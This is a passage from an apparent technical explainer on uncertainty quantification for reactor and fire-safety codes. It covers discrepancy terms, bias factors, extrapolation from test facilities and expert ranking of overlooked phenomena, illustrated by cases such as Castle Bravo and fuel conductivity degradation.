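The plain Gaussian process misses the true slope because any slope can fit perfectly with a suitable discrepancy. At x = 4, where the real value is 2.17, β = 0.65 gives 2.60 and needs a discrepancy of −0.43, while β = 0.50 gives 2.00 and needs +0.17. The same adjustment is possible at every x. Unlimited data would determine the real curve exactly within the range of the experiments, but not how it divides between βx and δ(x), so β is not identifiable.

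The priors therefore determine how the fit divides between the model and the discrepancy δ. *Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes* (2026) notes that parameter estimates from Kennedy and O'Hagan's method depend on the prior for the discrepancy even with infinite data. This matters less for someone who needs only the sum of the two terms. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O’Hagan calibration model* (2017) finds the method unstable for estimating parameters but more robust for predicting the physical response. A reactor analyst usually wants good parameter estimates too, because the fitted multipliers are meant for a plant calculation where nobody has measured δ.

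Several statisticians have added a rule that makes the parameter unique again. One rule defines the right parameter as the value that minimises the squared difference between model and reality over the range of conditions. For the simple machine, this gives an efficiency of about 0.57 for efforts up to 4 and 0.53 for efforts from 2 to 6, so the answer depends on the choice of experiments. *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models* (Plumlee, 2017) instead restricts the prior so that the discrepancy is orthogonal to the gradient of the model with respect to its parameters. The gradient of βx is x, so the condition becomes ∫ x δ(x) dx = 0, and solving it for β gives the same 0.57. Both rules produce a single answer, but it isn't the machine's efficiency. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026) points out that identifying a best-fitting parameter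 does not guarantee a true physical value or a reliable extrapolation.

### Fitting the discrepancy first

The modular Bayesian approach divides the error between δ and the multipliers in stages. The analyst estimates δ from one group of experiments with the multipliers at their nominal value of 1, then holds δ fixed and fits the multipliers to another group. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Inverse Uncertainty Quantification of Physical Model Parameters* (2021), Wu, Xie and colleagues list this approach among twelve methods for reactor codes and report that no PREMIUM team used it.

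Wu, Kozlowski and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Uncertainty Quantification using the Modular Bayesian Approach based on Gaussian Process*, applied this approach to the reactor code TRACE. Their data came from BFBT, a series of tests on a full-size rod bundle for a boiling water reactor. They used measurements of the void fraction, the share of the flow's cross-section that steam occupies, at four heights. Discarding 8 of the 86 tests as faulty or badly out of line left 312 measurements.

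They trained a Gaussian process for δ on 59 tests, as a function of pressure, flow, power and inlet temperature, and used the other 19 tests to fit five multipliers. The 59 tests had to surround the 19 in the space of those four conditions, because a Gaussian process interpolates well but can make large errors when it extrapolates. With an emulator trained on 380 TRACE runs, drawing 50,000 samples took 37 minutes of processor time instead of about 24 days.

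They also repeated the fit without δ. The intervals below are the reported means plus or minus two standard deviations.

| Multiplier | With the discrepancy term | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Heat transfer from wall to liquid water | 0.19 to 1.04 | 1.14 to 1.91 |
| Heat transfer when water boils only at the wall | 1.06 to 1.41 | 0.97 to 1.20 |
| Wall drag | 1.04 to 1.78 | 0.01 to 0.48 |
| Drag between steam and water, rod bundle | 1.11 to 1.57 | 1.39 to 1.56 |
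| Drag between steam and water, vessel | 0.54 to 1.92 | 0.27 to 0.60 |

Adding δ widened every interval, by between 10% and a factor of four, and also shifted them. For wall drag and for heat transfer to liquid water, the intervals with and without δ do not overlap, so an analyst who left out δ would have been confident in values that the fit with δ practically excludes. Wu and colleagues prefer the fit with δ because a separate validation showed that the fit without it had overfitted its 19 tests. They also say that they have not dealt with identifiability. The order of the stages determines how the error is divided, because any pattern that appears at nominal multipliers is attributed to δ first.

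Wang quantifies the benefit using 74 tests on a different bundle. Across 54 of them, the root-mean-square error in void fraction was 5.19% with nominal multipliers, 4.73% with multipliers fitted alongside δ and 5.23% with multipliers fitted without it. Including δ reduced the error only slightly, and the comparison is uneven. Wang had already used the 54 tests to train the discrepancy process, so the fit with δ drew on all 74 tests and the fit without it on only 20.

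All three of those error figures come from the code's predictions without δ. Wu and colleagues likewise recommend their fitted distributions for later studies of reactor design and safety. Anyone who samples those distributions in a plant calculation without adding δ is again doing only parametric propagation, though probably with better inputs.

### Letting the multiplier vary between tests

The hierarchical method, which did well in ATRIUM, needs no separate δ in the plant calculation because it represents the model discrepancy as variation in the multipliers between tests. Wang and colleagues applied it to all 86 BFBT tests, with one group per test and four multipliers. When they split the tests randomly into halves, the multiplier distributions differed clearly between halves with a one-level fit but hardly at all with the hierarchical one. On the tests used for fitting, the mean squared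 error fell at three of the four heights, from 3.93 to 2.67 at the lowest, but rose from 2.88 to 3.51 at the second.

Wang and colleagues estimated a wall-drag multiplier of 0.89, with a standard deviation of 0.12, where 1 is the nominal value. Wu and colleagues had obtained 1.41 with a discrepancy term and 0.25 without one, using nearly the same data from the same bundle. The studies differ in other ways, including the number of multipliers, so the method may not account for the whole difference. A reviewer who sees any one of these distributions in a plant analysis should ask for the result under the other two.

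In the simple machine example, a hierarchical fit works within the range of the data but fails beyond it. Without measurement error, if each test at an effort x between 0 and 4 has its own slope, the slopes fall from 0.65 to 0.54, with a mean of 0.593 and a standard deviation of 0.031. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation has a 95% interval of 0.53 to 0.65, which covers essentially every test in the range. At x = 6, it predicts work between 3.19 and 3.92, but the true value is 3.00. The distribution describes how much the slope varied, but not its steady fall as effort rose. A discrepancy function of x would at least retain that trend within the range of the data.

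Another difficulty is that if the code were wrong by the same proportion in all 86 tests, the mean of the multiplier would shift to compensate and the spread would stay small. Wang and colleagues included no separate δ because they saw no obvious discrepancy in these data, and they leave combining the hierarchical and modular methods to future work.

### From the experiments to the plant

The validation domain is the range of conditions in which someone has compared the model with measurements. Within it, a discrepancy term corrects the model's prediction, widens its uncertainty interval where tests are sparse, and improves with more data.

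Outside the domain, the zero-mean process returns to a correction of zero and an uncertainty of σ, as it did at 7 bar in the hypothetical example. This represents ignorance sensibly only if σ is large enough for the new conditions, and an analyst who estimated σ from the experiments has no evidence that it is. In the simple machine, the line with the true slope is off by at most 0.43 for efforts up to 4, but by 2.17 at an effort of 10. O'Hagan found the prediction acceptable at an effort of 6 but worse further out, and warns that even a wide interval may not be wide enough. Extra observations at efforts below 4 made no difference.

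Knowing the true parameter does not fix the prediction either. At x = 6, the true slope of 0.65 without a discrepancy term predicts 3.90, which is further from the real value of 3.00 than the prediction of about 3.43 from the wrong slope of 0.571. The true slope improves the prediction only if the model also describes friction well at x = 6.

The widening interval does not account for the change in size from a test facility to a plant, because Wu and colleagues' discrepancy depends on pressure, flow, power and inlet temperature but not on facility size. A plant at the same pressure and flow as the tests would count as interpolation, so its correction would have a narrow interval even though no test had represented its geometry. Most codes' quench-front errors changed sign between FEBA and PERICLES, so a discrepancy learned in FEBA from water speed and pressure alone would have shifted many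 PERICLES predictions in the wrong direction. The analyst could add size as an input, but two or three facilities provide only two or three sizes, all far smaller than the plant.

A more detailed simulation can provide some of the missing information. In the Bayesian approximation error technique, which Smyl reviews, an analyst runs a detailed and a simplified model on the same inputs, calculates the mean and covariance of the difference, and adds them to the measurement error when fitting the simplified model. An analyst could make the same comparison at plant scale, where measurements are lacking. The comparison would capture errors due to a coarse grid or a crude formula, but not errors that both models share.

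Li and Xiong's paper, from November 2026, tackles extrapolation directly. They split the discrepancy into three parts:

δ(x, θ; θᵖ) = α(x) + β(x)ᵀ(θ − θᵖ) + r(x, θ; θᵖ)

The intrinsic discrepancy α(x) remains even when θ equals its true physical value, θᵖ. The second term is a linear approximation to the error from using a wrong θ, and its coefficients β(x) are unrelated to the machine's slope. The remainder r is whatever that approximation misses. To make the split unique, the analyst specifies the integral of α over chosen regions of x, one per parameter, using zero if nothing better is known. The remainder and its gradient in θ must both be zero when θ equals θᵖ, and the remainder must average zero over the same regions.

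They report that the method accurately predicted how multilayer mirrors for extreme ultraviolet lithography behave at temperatures far above those in the training data, and that it clearly outperformed existing calibration methods. Extrapolation with a discrepancy term can therefore work in a real industrial case. Whether it would work for a reactor depends largely on the stated integrals.

For the simple machine, using the whole range from 0 to 4 as the region and keeping the default integral of zero gives a slope of 0.575. Using the region from 0 to 0.5, where friction hardly matters, with the same default gives 0.64, close to the true value of 0.65. Stating the correct integral for the whole range, about −0.60, would give exactly 0.65. Since the mathematics is the same each time, the improvement comes from knowing where the model is accurate or how wrong it is elsewhere. Restricting the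 region to low efforts also makes the slope estimate less precise, because fewer measurements determine it. For a reactor code, the equivalent of the low-effort region would be a flow regime in which engineers have independent grounds to trust the formulas.

If the code omits a process that occurs in the experiments, its effect is part of the measured error, so δ includes it within the range of the tests even if nobody has identified the cause. δ cannot include a process that is also missing from the experiments. Suppose the process that added 120 °C in the earlier example occurs only in a full-size plant. An analyst with a thousand tests in small facilities could estimate δ almost perfectly for those facilities, add it to the plant calculation, and still predict a temperature 120 °C too low. The fit would not reveal this error, so the search for such a process has to start from the physics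 of the plant.

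## Turning validation errors into a bias correction

Estimating a discrepancy function takes priors, an emulator and a lot of computing. A simpler method is to compare past predictions with measurements, calculate the average error (the model's bias) and how much the errors vary, and correct the new prediction accordingly. This treats the discrepancy as a constant with some scatter instead of a function of the conditions, so it relies on the new case resembling the old ones.

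### One prediction against one measurement

The basic comparison comes from ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), which engineers call V&V 20. ASME is the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The comparison error is

E = S − D

where S is the simulated value and D is the measured one (the data). Four separate errors contribute to it:

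E = δ_model + δ_num + δ_input − δ_D

The model's equations cause δ_model, solving them approximately causes δ_num, wrong input values cause δ_input, and the measurement causes δ_D. The analyst wants δ_model but knows only E. The analyst therefore estimates a standard uncertainty for each of the other three errors and, if they are independent, combines them:

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

If the errors are normally distributed, δ_model lies within E ± 2u_val with a probability of about 95%. The term u_input comes from propagating the input uncertainties, and when it is large, the model's own error is harder to detect in this comparison.

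In the earlier example, the calculated cladding temperature is 850 °C and the measured one is 880 °C, so E is −30 °C. With standard uncertainties of 4 °C for the numerical solution, 10 °C for the inputs and 8 °C for the measurement, u_val is about 13 °C. The model error then lies between −57 and −3 °C, so the model's temperatures are too low. If a poor thermocouple raises the measurement uncertainty to 30 °C, the interval widens to −94 to +34 °C and includes zero, even though the model is no better.

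A small E relative to u_val is therefore weak evidence of a good model. Eça, Dowding and Roache (2020), in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard*, stress that the procedure estimates the model's error and is not a pass/fail test. The procedure can also help judge a change to the equations. In its worked example, ASME analyses a finned tube twice, the second time including the thermal contact between fin and tube in the model.

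According to slides from Sandia National Laboratories, V&V 20 deals mainly with single output values and with systems that behave the same way each time. One validation comparison gives the error under one set of conditions, so predicting the error in a new case takes many such comparisons.

### Bias factors for fire models

A fire in a nuclear plant can disable the cables that power and control safety equipment, so analysts calculate how hot the cables would get. NRC and EPRI's *Verification and Validation of Selected Fire Models for Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (2016) compares five fire models with several hundred experiments from 16 test series. EPRI is the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the power industry. For each model and each output, the method reduces the comparisons to two numbers:

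1. The analyst expresses every prediction p and measurement d as a change from the normal surroundings, for example as a temperature rise, and takes the logarithm of p/d.
2. The standard deviation s of these logarithms describes the total scatter. The calculation gives equal weight to each tenth of the measured range, so that a cluster of readings at low temperatures does not dominate.
3. Part of the scatter comes from the experiments. Their relative standard deviation σ_E covers both the measurements and the uncertain inputs of the tests. Removing it leaves the scatter of the model, σ_M² = s² − σ_E².
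4. The bias factor b is the exponential of the average logarithm, with a correction that is small unless the scatter is large. A value of 1.10 means that the model overpredicts by 10% on average.

For a new prediction p, the method treats the true value as normally distributed, with

mean = p / b
standard deviation = σ_M × p / b

The probability that the true value exceeds a threshold x is then

P = ½ erfc[(x − mean) / (√2 × standard deviation)]

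where erfc is the complementary error function, available in any spreadsheet.

Suppose that cables fail at 330 °C and that the Fire Dynamics Simulator (FDS), which solves the equations of gas flow on a fine grid, predicts a peak of 300 °C in a room at 20 °C. The predicted rise is 280 °C, and failure requires a rise of 310 °C. For the temperature of heated objects, the published values for FDS are b = 0.99 and σ_M = 0.17. The corrected rise is 280/0.99, or 283 °C, with a standard deviation of 48 °C. The threshold is 27 °C above the mean, and the probability of exceeding it is about 29%. An analyst who used only the predicted 300 °C would conclude that the cables survive.

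NRC and EPRI print 0.40 for the last step, but their numbers give 0.29. Someone apparently copied the value inside the erfc function, 27/(48√2), which equals 0.40, in place of the result.

In its 2012 fire-modelling guidelines, the NRC had worked the same example with an earlier version of FDS and statistics from only 26 experiments. With b = 1.02 and σ_M = 0.13, it calculated a probability of 16%. The predicted temperature is the same in both documents, so the near-doubling comes entirely from the validation statistics.

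The 2016 statistics allow the same calculation for two simpler models, MAGIC and CFAST, which divide a room into a hot upper layer and a cool lower one.

| Model | Bias factor | Scatter σ_M | Chance of exceeding 330 °C after a prediction of 300 °C | The same after a prediction of 200 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDS | 0.99 | 0.17 | 29% | 0.002% |
| MAGIC | 1.04 | 0.38 | 35% | 2% |
| CFAST | 1.25 | 0.49 | 22% | 1% |

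MAGIC's bias is nearly as small as that of FDS because its overpredictions and underpredictions almost cancel. But its scatter is more than twice as large, so a prediction of 200 °C from MAGIC implies a much greater chance of cable failure than the same prediction from FDS. The 0.002% for FDS is unreliable as a literal probability, because a few hundred experiments cannot confirm that errors still follow a normal distribution four standard deviations from the mean.

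These probabilities cover only the model's error. According to the NRC, the inputs are usually the larger source of uncertainty, above all the fire's heat release rate. The temperature rise grows roughly as the two-thirds power of that rate, so a 15% standard deviation in the rate produces a standard deviation of about 10% in the temperature rise. In the FDS example that is 28 °C, which combines with the model's 48 °C to give 56 °C and raises the probability of failure from 29% to 31%. Overholt and Clouthier (2014), in *Combined Analysis Of Fire Model Uncertainty And Input Parameter Uncertainty*, combined the two sources for gas temperatures calculated with CFAST.

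### Carrying errors from test facilities to a reactor

Fire researchers can burn things in full-size rooms. Reactor analysts have only scaled-down facilities, so they must also decide whether an error measured there applies to the plant. The University of Pisa built a method around this step, the Uncertainty Method based upon Accuracy Extrapolation (UMAE). Pisa used this kind of method in BEMUSE. Petruzzi (2016), in *The CASUALIDAD Method for Uncertainty Evaluations of Best-Estimate Code Calculations*, calls such output-error methods the only demonstrated working alternative to input propagation. They proceed as follows:

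1. The analyst collects measurements of the relevant accident, typically from integral test facilities, which reproduce a whole cooling system on a smaller scale.
2. The analyst simulates those tests and records the differences between calculation and measurement. Only errors that meet a set of acceptance conditions enter the database.
3. The analyst divides the plant into computational cells by the same rules as the facilities, and shows that the calculated plant accident is consistent with the data from a qualified test.
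4. The analyst extrapolates the recorded errors to the plant and places them around the plant calculation as uncertainty bands.

A later version, the Code with capability of Internal Assessment of Uncertainty (CIAU), builds the method into the code, so a plant calculation also produces uncertainty bands.

The recorded errors include anything that went wrong in simulating the tests, whether from the equations, the grid or the user. Petruzzi contrasts this with input propagation, where analysts select a few tens of about 100,000 inputs and every run repeats any error in the code or its grid.

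Critics doubt that the facility and the plant are similar enough. A small facility has more wall area for its volume, so it loses proportionately more heat, and its narrow vessels may suppress flows that a large vessel allows. The code's errors for the facility may therefore differ from its errors for the plant. Step 3 of the Pisa method is meant to address this objection. Using the same rules for the grid removes one source of inconsistency, and PREMIUM showed how much such choices matter. The consistency check is less convincing because it compares facility measurements with a *calculation* of the plant. If the code lacks a process that occurs only at full size, the plant calculation will omit it too and will misleadingly resemble the small-scale test.

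Averaging errors from several facilities can also hide a trend. Suppose a code's temperature rise is 2% too high in a facility at 1/1,000 scale, 1% too low at 1/100 and 4% too low at 1/10. The average error is −1%, but if the trend continues, the calculated rise for the full-size plant will be 7% too low. Petruzzi concedes that the method of combining errors from different facilities does not rest on fundamental principles and needs its own detailed validation.

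### Validation as the mirror image of licensing

Mendizábal Sanz works out what a validation result has to establish before it can support a licence. Licensing compares the calculated value Y with the regulatory limit L, while validation compares it with the real value. For a deliberately pessimistic method that produces a single result, two inequalities are enough:

If Y_real < Y and Y < L, then Y_real < L.

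Nobody can check the first inequality for an accident that has never happened, so the analyst checks it in a test facility. This check supports a conclusion about the plant only if a method that is pessimistic in the facility is also pessimistic in the plant.

In a BEPU analysis, Y has a distribution, so a calculation can be more or less pessimistic. Mendizábal Sanz measures this by the degree of conservativeness, which is the probability that the calculated value exceeds the real one. Licensing requires at least 95% of the calculated values to lie below the limit, and validation requires at least a chosen share of them to lie above the measurement. If that share is more than 5%, the real value is below the 95th percentile of the calculation, and that percentile is below the limit. When each statement has 95% confidence, both are true with at least 90% confidence, because the two 5% chances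 of error add up to at most 10%. The argument again assumes that the method is at least as conservative in the plant as in the facility.

A comparison with experiment can have three outcomes. The last column of the table applies Wilks's reasoning to them, giving the number of random runs that must all exceed the measurement to establish the stated share with 95% confidence.

| Outcome | Position of the real value | Share of calculated values above it | Runs needed |
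|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Below almost all calculated values | Close to 100% | 59, for a share of at least 95% |
| Realistic | Near the middle | About 50% | 5, for a share of at least 50% |
| Anticonservative | Above most calculated values | Close to 0% | 1, for a share of at least 5% |

The minimum requirement is weak because a single random run above the measurement satisfies it, so a somewhat anticonservative method can pass. In the earlier example, the calculated temperatures had a mean of 990 °C and a standard deviation of 60 °C. If the real value in a test were 1,080 °C, about 7% of the calculated values would exceed it, just enough to pass. If it were 1,110 °C, only about 2% would exceed it and the method would fail.

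Validation would thus catch the 120 °C error if the error appeared in a validation facility, but if it appeared only in the full-size plant, the extrapolation condition would be false. Mendizábal Sanz suggests satisfying that condition by adding penalties to the plant calculation but not to the validation calculation, though the argument does not determine how large the penalties should be.

### How the correction goes wrong

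The fire-model formula treats b and σ_M as exactly known, which is reasonable only with many tests. For normally distributed errors, an upper 95/95 limit is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean with unlimited tests, about 2.4 with 20 tests and about 4.2 with 5. In the FDS cable example, the limit on the temperature rise would be 362 °C with unlimited tests, 398 °C with 20 and 485 °C with 5. A single unusual test series can also skew the whole distribution of errors, as NRC and EPRI show with a series that had vents in the ceiling. They still use the normal distribution because any other would make the method much harder to apply.

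The tests must also resemble the case at hand. The NRC asks analysts to check that ratios such as flame height to ceiling height fall within the range of the experiments. In one of its examples the ratio was 1.6, but the experiments of the time covered only 0.2 to 1.0, so the guidelines advised against using the models. Experiments added by 2016 extended the range to 1.6. Data may be sparse even within the range. The 2012 comparison had few FDS temperatures above 300 °C, and those did not necessarily follow the trend of the rest. The cable example, with a prediction of 300 °C and a threshold of 330 °C, falls in this region.

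Some tests are poor evidence of a model's accuracy because its developers used them to build it. One formula for gas temperatures in mechanically ventilated rooms agrees well with a series of fire tests from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, but NRC and EPRI point out that those tests were used to develop the formula.

Errors can cancel inside a single calculation too. Suppose a code underestimates the flow of water out through a break, which makes the cladding 60 °C too cool, and also underestimates heat transfer, which makes it 60 °C too hot. Every test under those conditions shows a bias of zero. If the heat-transfer error shrinks to 20 °C in the plant, the calculated temperature will be 40 °C too low, despite the zero bias in the tests. Separate-effects tests, which isolate one process, can reveal the two errors. Mendizábal Sanz recommends calibrating and validating the submodels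 on such tests and then validating the whole code on integral tests, because the submodels interact.

The most tempting misuse of a bias correction is to lower a predicted hazard by dividing it by a bias factor b above 1. In an example from the NRC, MAGIC predicts that cables will receive 6 kW of radiant heat per square metre, the level that damages them. With b = 1.07 and σ_M = 0.36, the probability of reaching that level is only 42%. The 2016 values for heat flux to such targets, from a newer version of MAGIC, are b = 0.85 and σ_M = 0.66, which give a probability of 59% for the same prediction. An analyst who had corrected for a 7% overprediction would have needed to raise the prediction instead.

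A reviewer can check how much such credit changes a result by repeating the calculation with b set to 1 wherever it exceeds 1. For CFAST's prediction of 300 °C, this raises the probability of cable failure from 22% to 41%. Analysts who set limits to prevent accidental nuclear chain reactions generally refuse such credit.

The bias correction lowers predictions most for smoke. The 2016 bias factors for smoke concentration are 2.63 for FDS, 3.42 for CFAST and 3.71 for MAGIC, with a scatter between 0.60 and 0.68. At a scatter of 0.68, the assumed normal distribution gives a probability of about 7% to a negative smoke concentration, which is impossible. NRC and EPRI suggest that the models overpredict because they do not account for smoke that settles on walls and ceilings. If so, the bias factor compensates for the missing deposition, and its value depends on the rooms in the tests. In a room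 whose surfaces collect less smoke, dividing the prediction by these factors would give a concentration that is too low.

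## Searching for physical phenomena the model omits

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a new kind of thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. The designers had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons of TNT according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, or 5 to 6 according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles (18,000 km²) and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

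The bomb's fuel was lithium deuteride, in which about 40% of the lithium was the isotope lithium-6. A neutron splits a lithium-6 nucleus and produces tritium, which fuses easily with the deuterium. The rest of the lithium was lithium-7, which the designers assumed would not react. But the fast neutrons in the explosion split lithium-7 too, and the extra tritium led to much more fusion.

Suppose the designers had put distributions on every input to their calculation and obtained a mean yield of 6 megatons with a standard deviation of 20%. Their 95th percentile would have been about 8 megatons, and the actual yield of 15 megatons would have been 7.5 standard deviations above the mean. Sampling the lithium-6 content more carefully would not have helped, because lithium-7 would still have contributed nothing in every run. Nothing known about the included reactions would have justified a distribution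 wide enough to reach 15 megatons.

The designers knew the lithium-7 was there but wrongly assumed that it did nothing. An assumption like that can be written down and challenged, and nuclear engineers have a formal procedure for doing so.

### The phenomena identification and ranking table

In a phenomena identification and ranking table (PIRT), a panel of experts lists and ranks the physical processes that could matter in an accident. The steps below combine the description in the NRC's *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table Process* with common practice in reactor studies.

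1. The sponsor defines the plant, the accident and the output of interest, such as the peak cladding temperature. A process can be important for one output and irrelevant to another.
2. A contractor, often a national laboratory, reviews what the literature already says.
3. The sponsor convenes the panel. For a table on fires in nuclear plants, Nowlen, Olivier and colleagues (2008), in *A phenomena identification and ranking table (PIRT) exercise*, report a panel of seven fire scientists from several countries, with Sandia National Laboratories running the discussion.
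4. The panel divides the accident into phases and the plant into components. For each combination, it lists every process that could plausibly occur.
5. The panel ranks each process by its importance to the chosen output and by how well anyone understands it.
6. The panel records its reasons, so that others can dispute them.

The two rankings together determine what the code must contain and where the sponsor should spend money on experiments.

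| Importance | Well understood | Poorly understood |
|---|---|---|
| High | The code needs a model of the process, validated against experiments, and the analyst samples its uncertainty | The sponsor needs new experiments, and the analyst makes a pessimistic assumption until they are done |
| Low | A simple model is enough | The analyst may leave the process out |

The bottom right cell is the most dangerous. If nobody understands a process well, the judgment that it is unimportant is also uncertain, yet usually no one models it or pays for tests. A reviewer should ask for the evidence behind every low ranking in that cell.

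An early table for large pipe breaks, *Phenomena identification and ranking tables (PIRT) for LBLOCA*, used two groups to address part of this problem. A panel of experts named the processes it considered most important. In parallel, a team of experienced analysts listed all plausible processes, however unimportant they seemed, and then ranked them. Listing before ranking is useful because a person who thinks a process doesn't matter is unlikely to mention it. Engineers have also had a second panel check a finished table for processes the first panel ignored, for example in work on boiling water reactors.

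### Why a panel can share a blind spot

Adding experts helps only if they overlook different things. Suppose seven experts each have an independent 50% chance of thinking of a certain process. The probability that all seven miss it is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that everyone in the field has learned from the same experiments, in which the process never appeared, so nobody on the panel can think of it. The probability that all seven miss it rises to about 10.7%, and expanding the panel to 23 experts would lower it only to about 10%.

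High-burnup fuel is a real example. Burnup is the energy the fuel has produced per tonne of uranium, and the limit in US plants is about 62 gigawatt-days per tonne (GWd/t), averaged along a rod. The 2001 report *Phenomenon Identification and Ranking Tables (PIRTs) for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents*, by Boyack, Motta and 21 colleagues, covered such fuel. Engineers already knew that pellets can crumble during a loss-of-coolant accident. But in the available tests, the pieces were large compared with the hole in a burst tube and did not move far, so the NRC gave the subject a low priority.

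Later tests in the Halden research reactor in Norway, and then at Studsvik in Sweden, showed that fuel above about 67 GWd/t can turn to powder, as Capps, Jensen and colleagues recount in *A Critical Review of High Burnup Fuel Fragmentation, Relocation, and Dispersal*. The powder can slump into the swollen part of the tube or escape through the burst into the reactor vessel. This could invalidate assumptions about whether the core remains coolable. The NRC eventually sponsored a table on this subject alone, *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Tables on High Burnup Fuel Fragmentation, Relocation, Dispersal* (Palazov, Bolger and colleagues, 2024). One of its eight authors, Wolfgang Wiesenack, had also worked on the 2001 report.

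Crumbling was therefore known all along, and its low priority was reasonable for the burnups that people had tested but wrong for higher ones. A ranking needs a stated range of conditions, just as a validated model does, and the panel should reconsider it when plants move outside that range. The range will soon matter again because the US industry wants to raise burnup to about 75 GWd/t, and *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis* (2026) treats fragmentation as a central safety question in that plan.

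### Fuel that conducts heat less well as it ages

Fuel pellets consist of uranium dioxide, which conducts heat less well as fission products build up and radiation damages the crystal. The centre of a pellet then has to be hotter to push the same heat out. For a cylindrical pellet with uniform conductivity, the difference between centre and surface is

ΔT = q / (4πk)

where q is the heat produced per metre of rod and k is the conductivity. At 20 kilowatts per metre, a conductivity of 3 watts per metre per degree gives a difference of about 530 °C. If the conductivity falls to 2, the difference is about 800 °C, and the pellet is on average some 130 °C hotter. When a pipe breaks, this extra stored heat flows into the cladding. These are illustrative values, but they show why an analyst who sampled k within 10% of its value for fresh fuel would not have covered the effect.

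Several fuel codes that the NRC had approved left out the loss of conductivity. These codes calculate the condition of the fuel before an accident and pass it to the accident code, so their errors also affected realistic analyses. In the meeting transcript *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Thermal Hydraulic Phenomena Subcommittee* (NRC, 2013), Paul Clifford of the NRC told the agency's independent advisers that test results on the effect were inconclusive when the NRC approved the codes. Halden measurements from the early 1990s confirmed the effect, but plants kept using the old codes. Clifford said the root cause was the use of the codes far beyond their valid range. Before 1990, the temperature data reached a burnup of only about 40 GWd/t, and Clifford suggested that the NRC perhaps should not have allowed 62 GWd/t at the time.

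Sam Armijo, a member of the committee, reasonably objected that developers had calibrated the codes against data from high-burnup fuel, so the codes must already account for the effect. Clifford replied that they had tuned the release of fission gas, which can be measured by puncturing a used rod. The codes matched the gas data, but their fuel temperature, and therefore their stored heat, was too low. When the developers of the NRC's own fuel code raised its fuel temperatures, they had to change four or five gas-release parameters to match the same gas data. Fitted multipliers have the same problem, and a comparison with gas measurements alone would not have exposed it.

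The NRC warned the industry in October 2009 with Information Notice 2009-23. In December 2011, Westinghouse reported that the effect could raise the peak cladding temperature at one plant by more than 100 °F (56 °C), and the NRC issued a second notice, 2011-21. In February 2012, the NRC demanded analyses from 11 plants whose reported peaks were already above 2,000 °F, because the correction could take them past the limit of 2,200 °F. A year later, the estimated effects across the industry ranged from zero to 200 or 300 °F.

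Annacone's *Report Pursuant to 10 CFR 50.46* (2013) gives the corrections for Duke Energy's McGuire and Catawba plants, where the calculated cladding temperature peaks twice while the core refills. The correction added 114 °F (63 °C) to the first peak but only 15 °F (8 °C) to the second, which determined the licensed result. The first peak probably rose more because stored heat matters most early in the accident. Both increases already include a reduction for the lower peak power of older fuel.

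For the two Catawba reactors, the changes to that second peak were as follows.

| Entry | Peak cladding temperature |
|---|---|
| Original analysis | 2,028 °F |
| Five errors reported from 2001 to 2005 | +117 °F |
| Loss of conductivity, with lower peak power | +15 °F |
| Newer version of the fuel code | −75 °F |
| Result | 2,085 °F |

The calculated temperature fell by a net 60 °F in the year that Duke added a missing phenomenon. A reviewer who looks only at the net change will overlook the discovery, so it is better to ask for each correction separately and add up the absolute values.

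Duke's result stayed below the limit because the earlier analysis had left enough margin, but other plants had less. Three Mile Island Alert's *ECCS Computer Codes wrong for Davis Besse and TMI and Oconee* (2014), a campaign group's copy of a notice filed with the NRC, concerns the codes that the supplier AREVA used for plants designed by Babcock & Wilcox. Correcting the conductivity in those codes raised the calculated peak temperature above the 2,200 °F limit.

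### Debris in the emergency water

After a large pipe break, the emergency pumps eventually run out of stored water. They then recirculate water from the bottom of the containment building through the core, drawing it through strainers that keep out debris. A code that calculates cladding temperatures takes the pump flow as an input, and the range for that input normally describes how well a working pump performs. If insulation from nearby pipes clogs the strainers, the pumps lose suction and the real flow can fall far below that range.

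On 28 July 1992, a relief valve opened by mistake at Barsebäck 2, a boiling water reactor in Sweden. The steam jet tore mineral wool insulation from the pipes, and water carried some of it into the pool that supplied the containment sprays. After about 70 minutes, the operators had to stop the pumps and backflush two clogged strainers. The Swedish authorities ordered five older reactors shut down until their owners dealt with the problem. From 1993 to 1996, the NRC sent American operators three bulletins on clogged strainers, one prompted by an unexpected blockage at a US plant.

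NRC guidance from 1974 already let designers assume that debris would block half of the strainer area. By 1985 the agency had concluded that this assumption was inadequate, but it did not require existing plants to change. The models therefore allowed for debris but did not describe how much insulation a steam jet would strip, how much of it would reach the strainer, or how the layer would behave there.

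In 1996 the NRC opened Generic Safety Issue 191 to examine the same problem in pressurized water reactors. Experiments showed that a uniform layer of fibre about 3 mm thick can trap fine particles and obstruct the water more than a thicker, looser layer does. Covering a 20 m² strainer with such a layer takes only 60 litres of fibre. An analyst who assumed the largest possible amount of insulation, thinking this was pessimistic, could have missed the worst case.

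Chemical effects were recognised later still. The emergency water contains boric acid and other chemicals, and over days it dissolves aluminium and some kinds of insulation. As the water cools, solids can form and seal the layer of fibre. The NRC's advisory committee pressed the agency on this in 2003, and laboratory tests over the next few years confirmed that chemical deposits could greatly increase the layer's resistance to flow.

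Operators of pressurized water reactors corrected the problem mostly by changing the plants. They installed much larger strainers, often with more than ten times the old area, and some replaced insulation or changed the chemicals. On a 400 m² strainer, the 3 mm layer would take 1.2 m³ of fibre. Many plants still could not easily show that no break would produce too much debris. A rule proposed in the Federal Register (2014) included a risk-informed treatment of debris, which weighs how likely a harmful amount is, and NRC staff kept that option in their draft of the final rule. A clogged strainer also adds an accident sequence that a risk assessment may lack, in which one cause disables several pumps.

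### Boron left behind in the core

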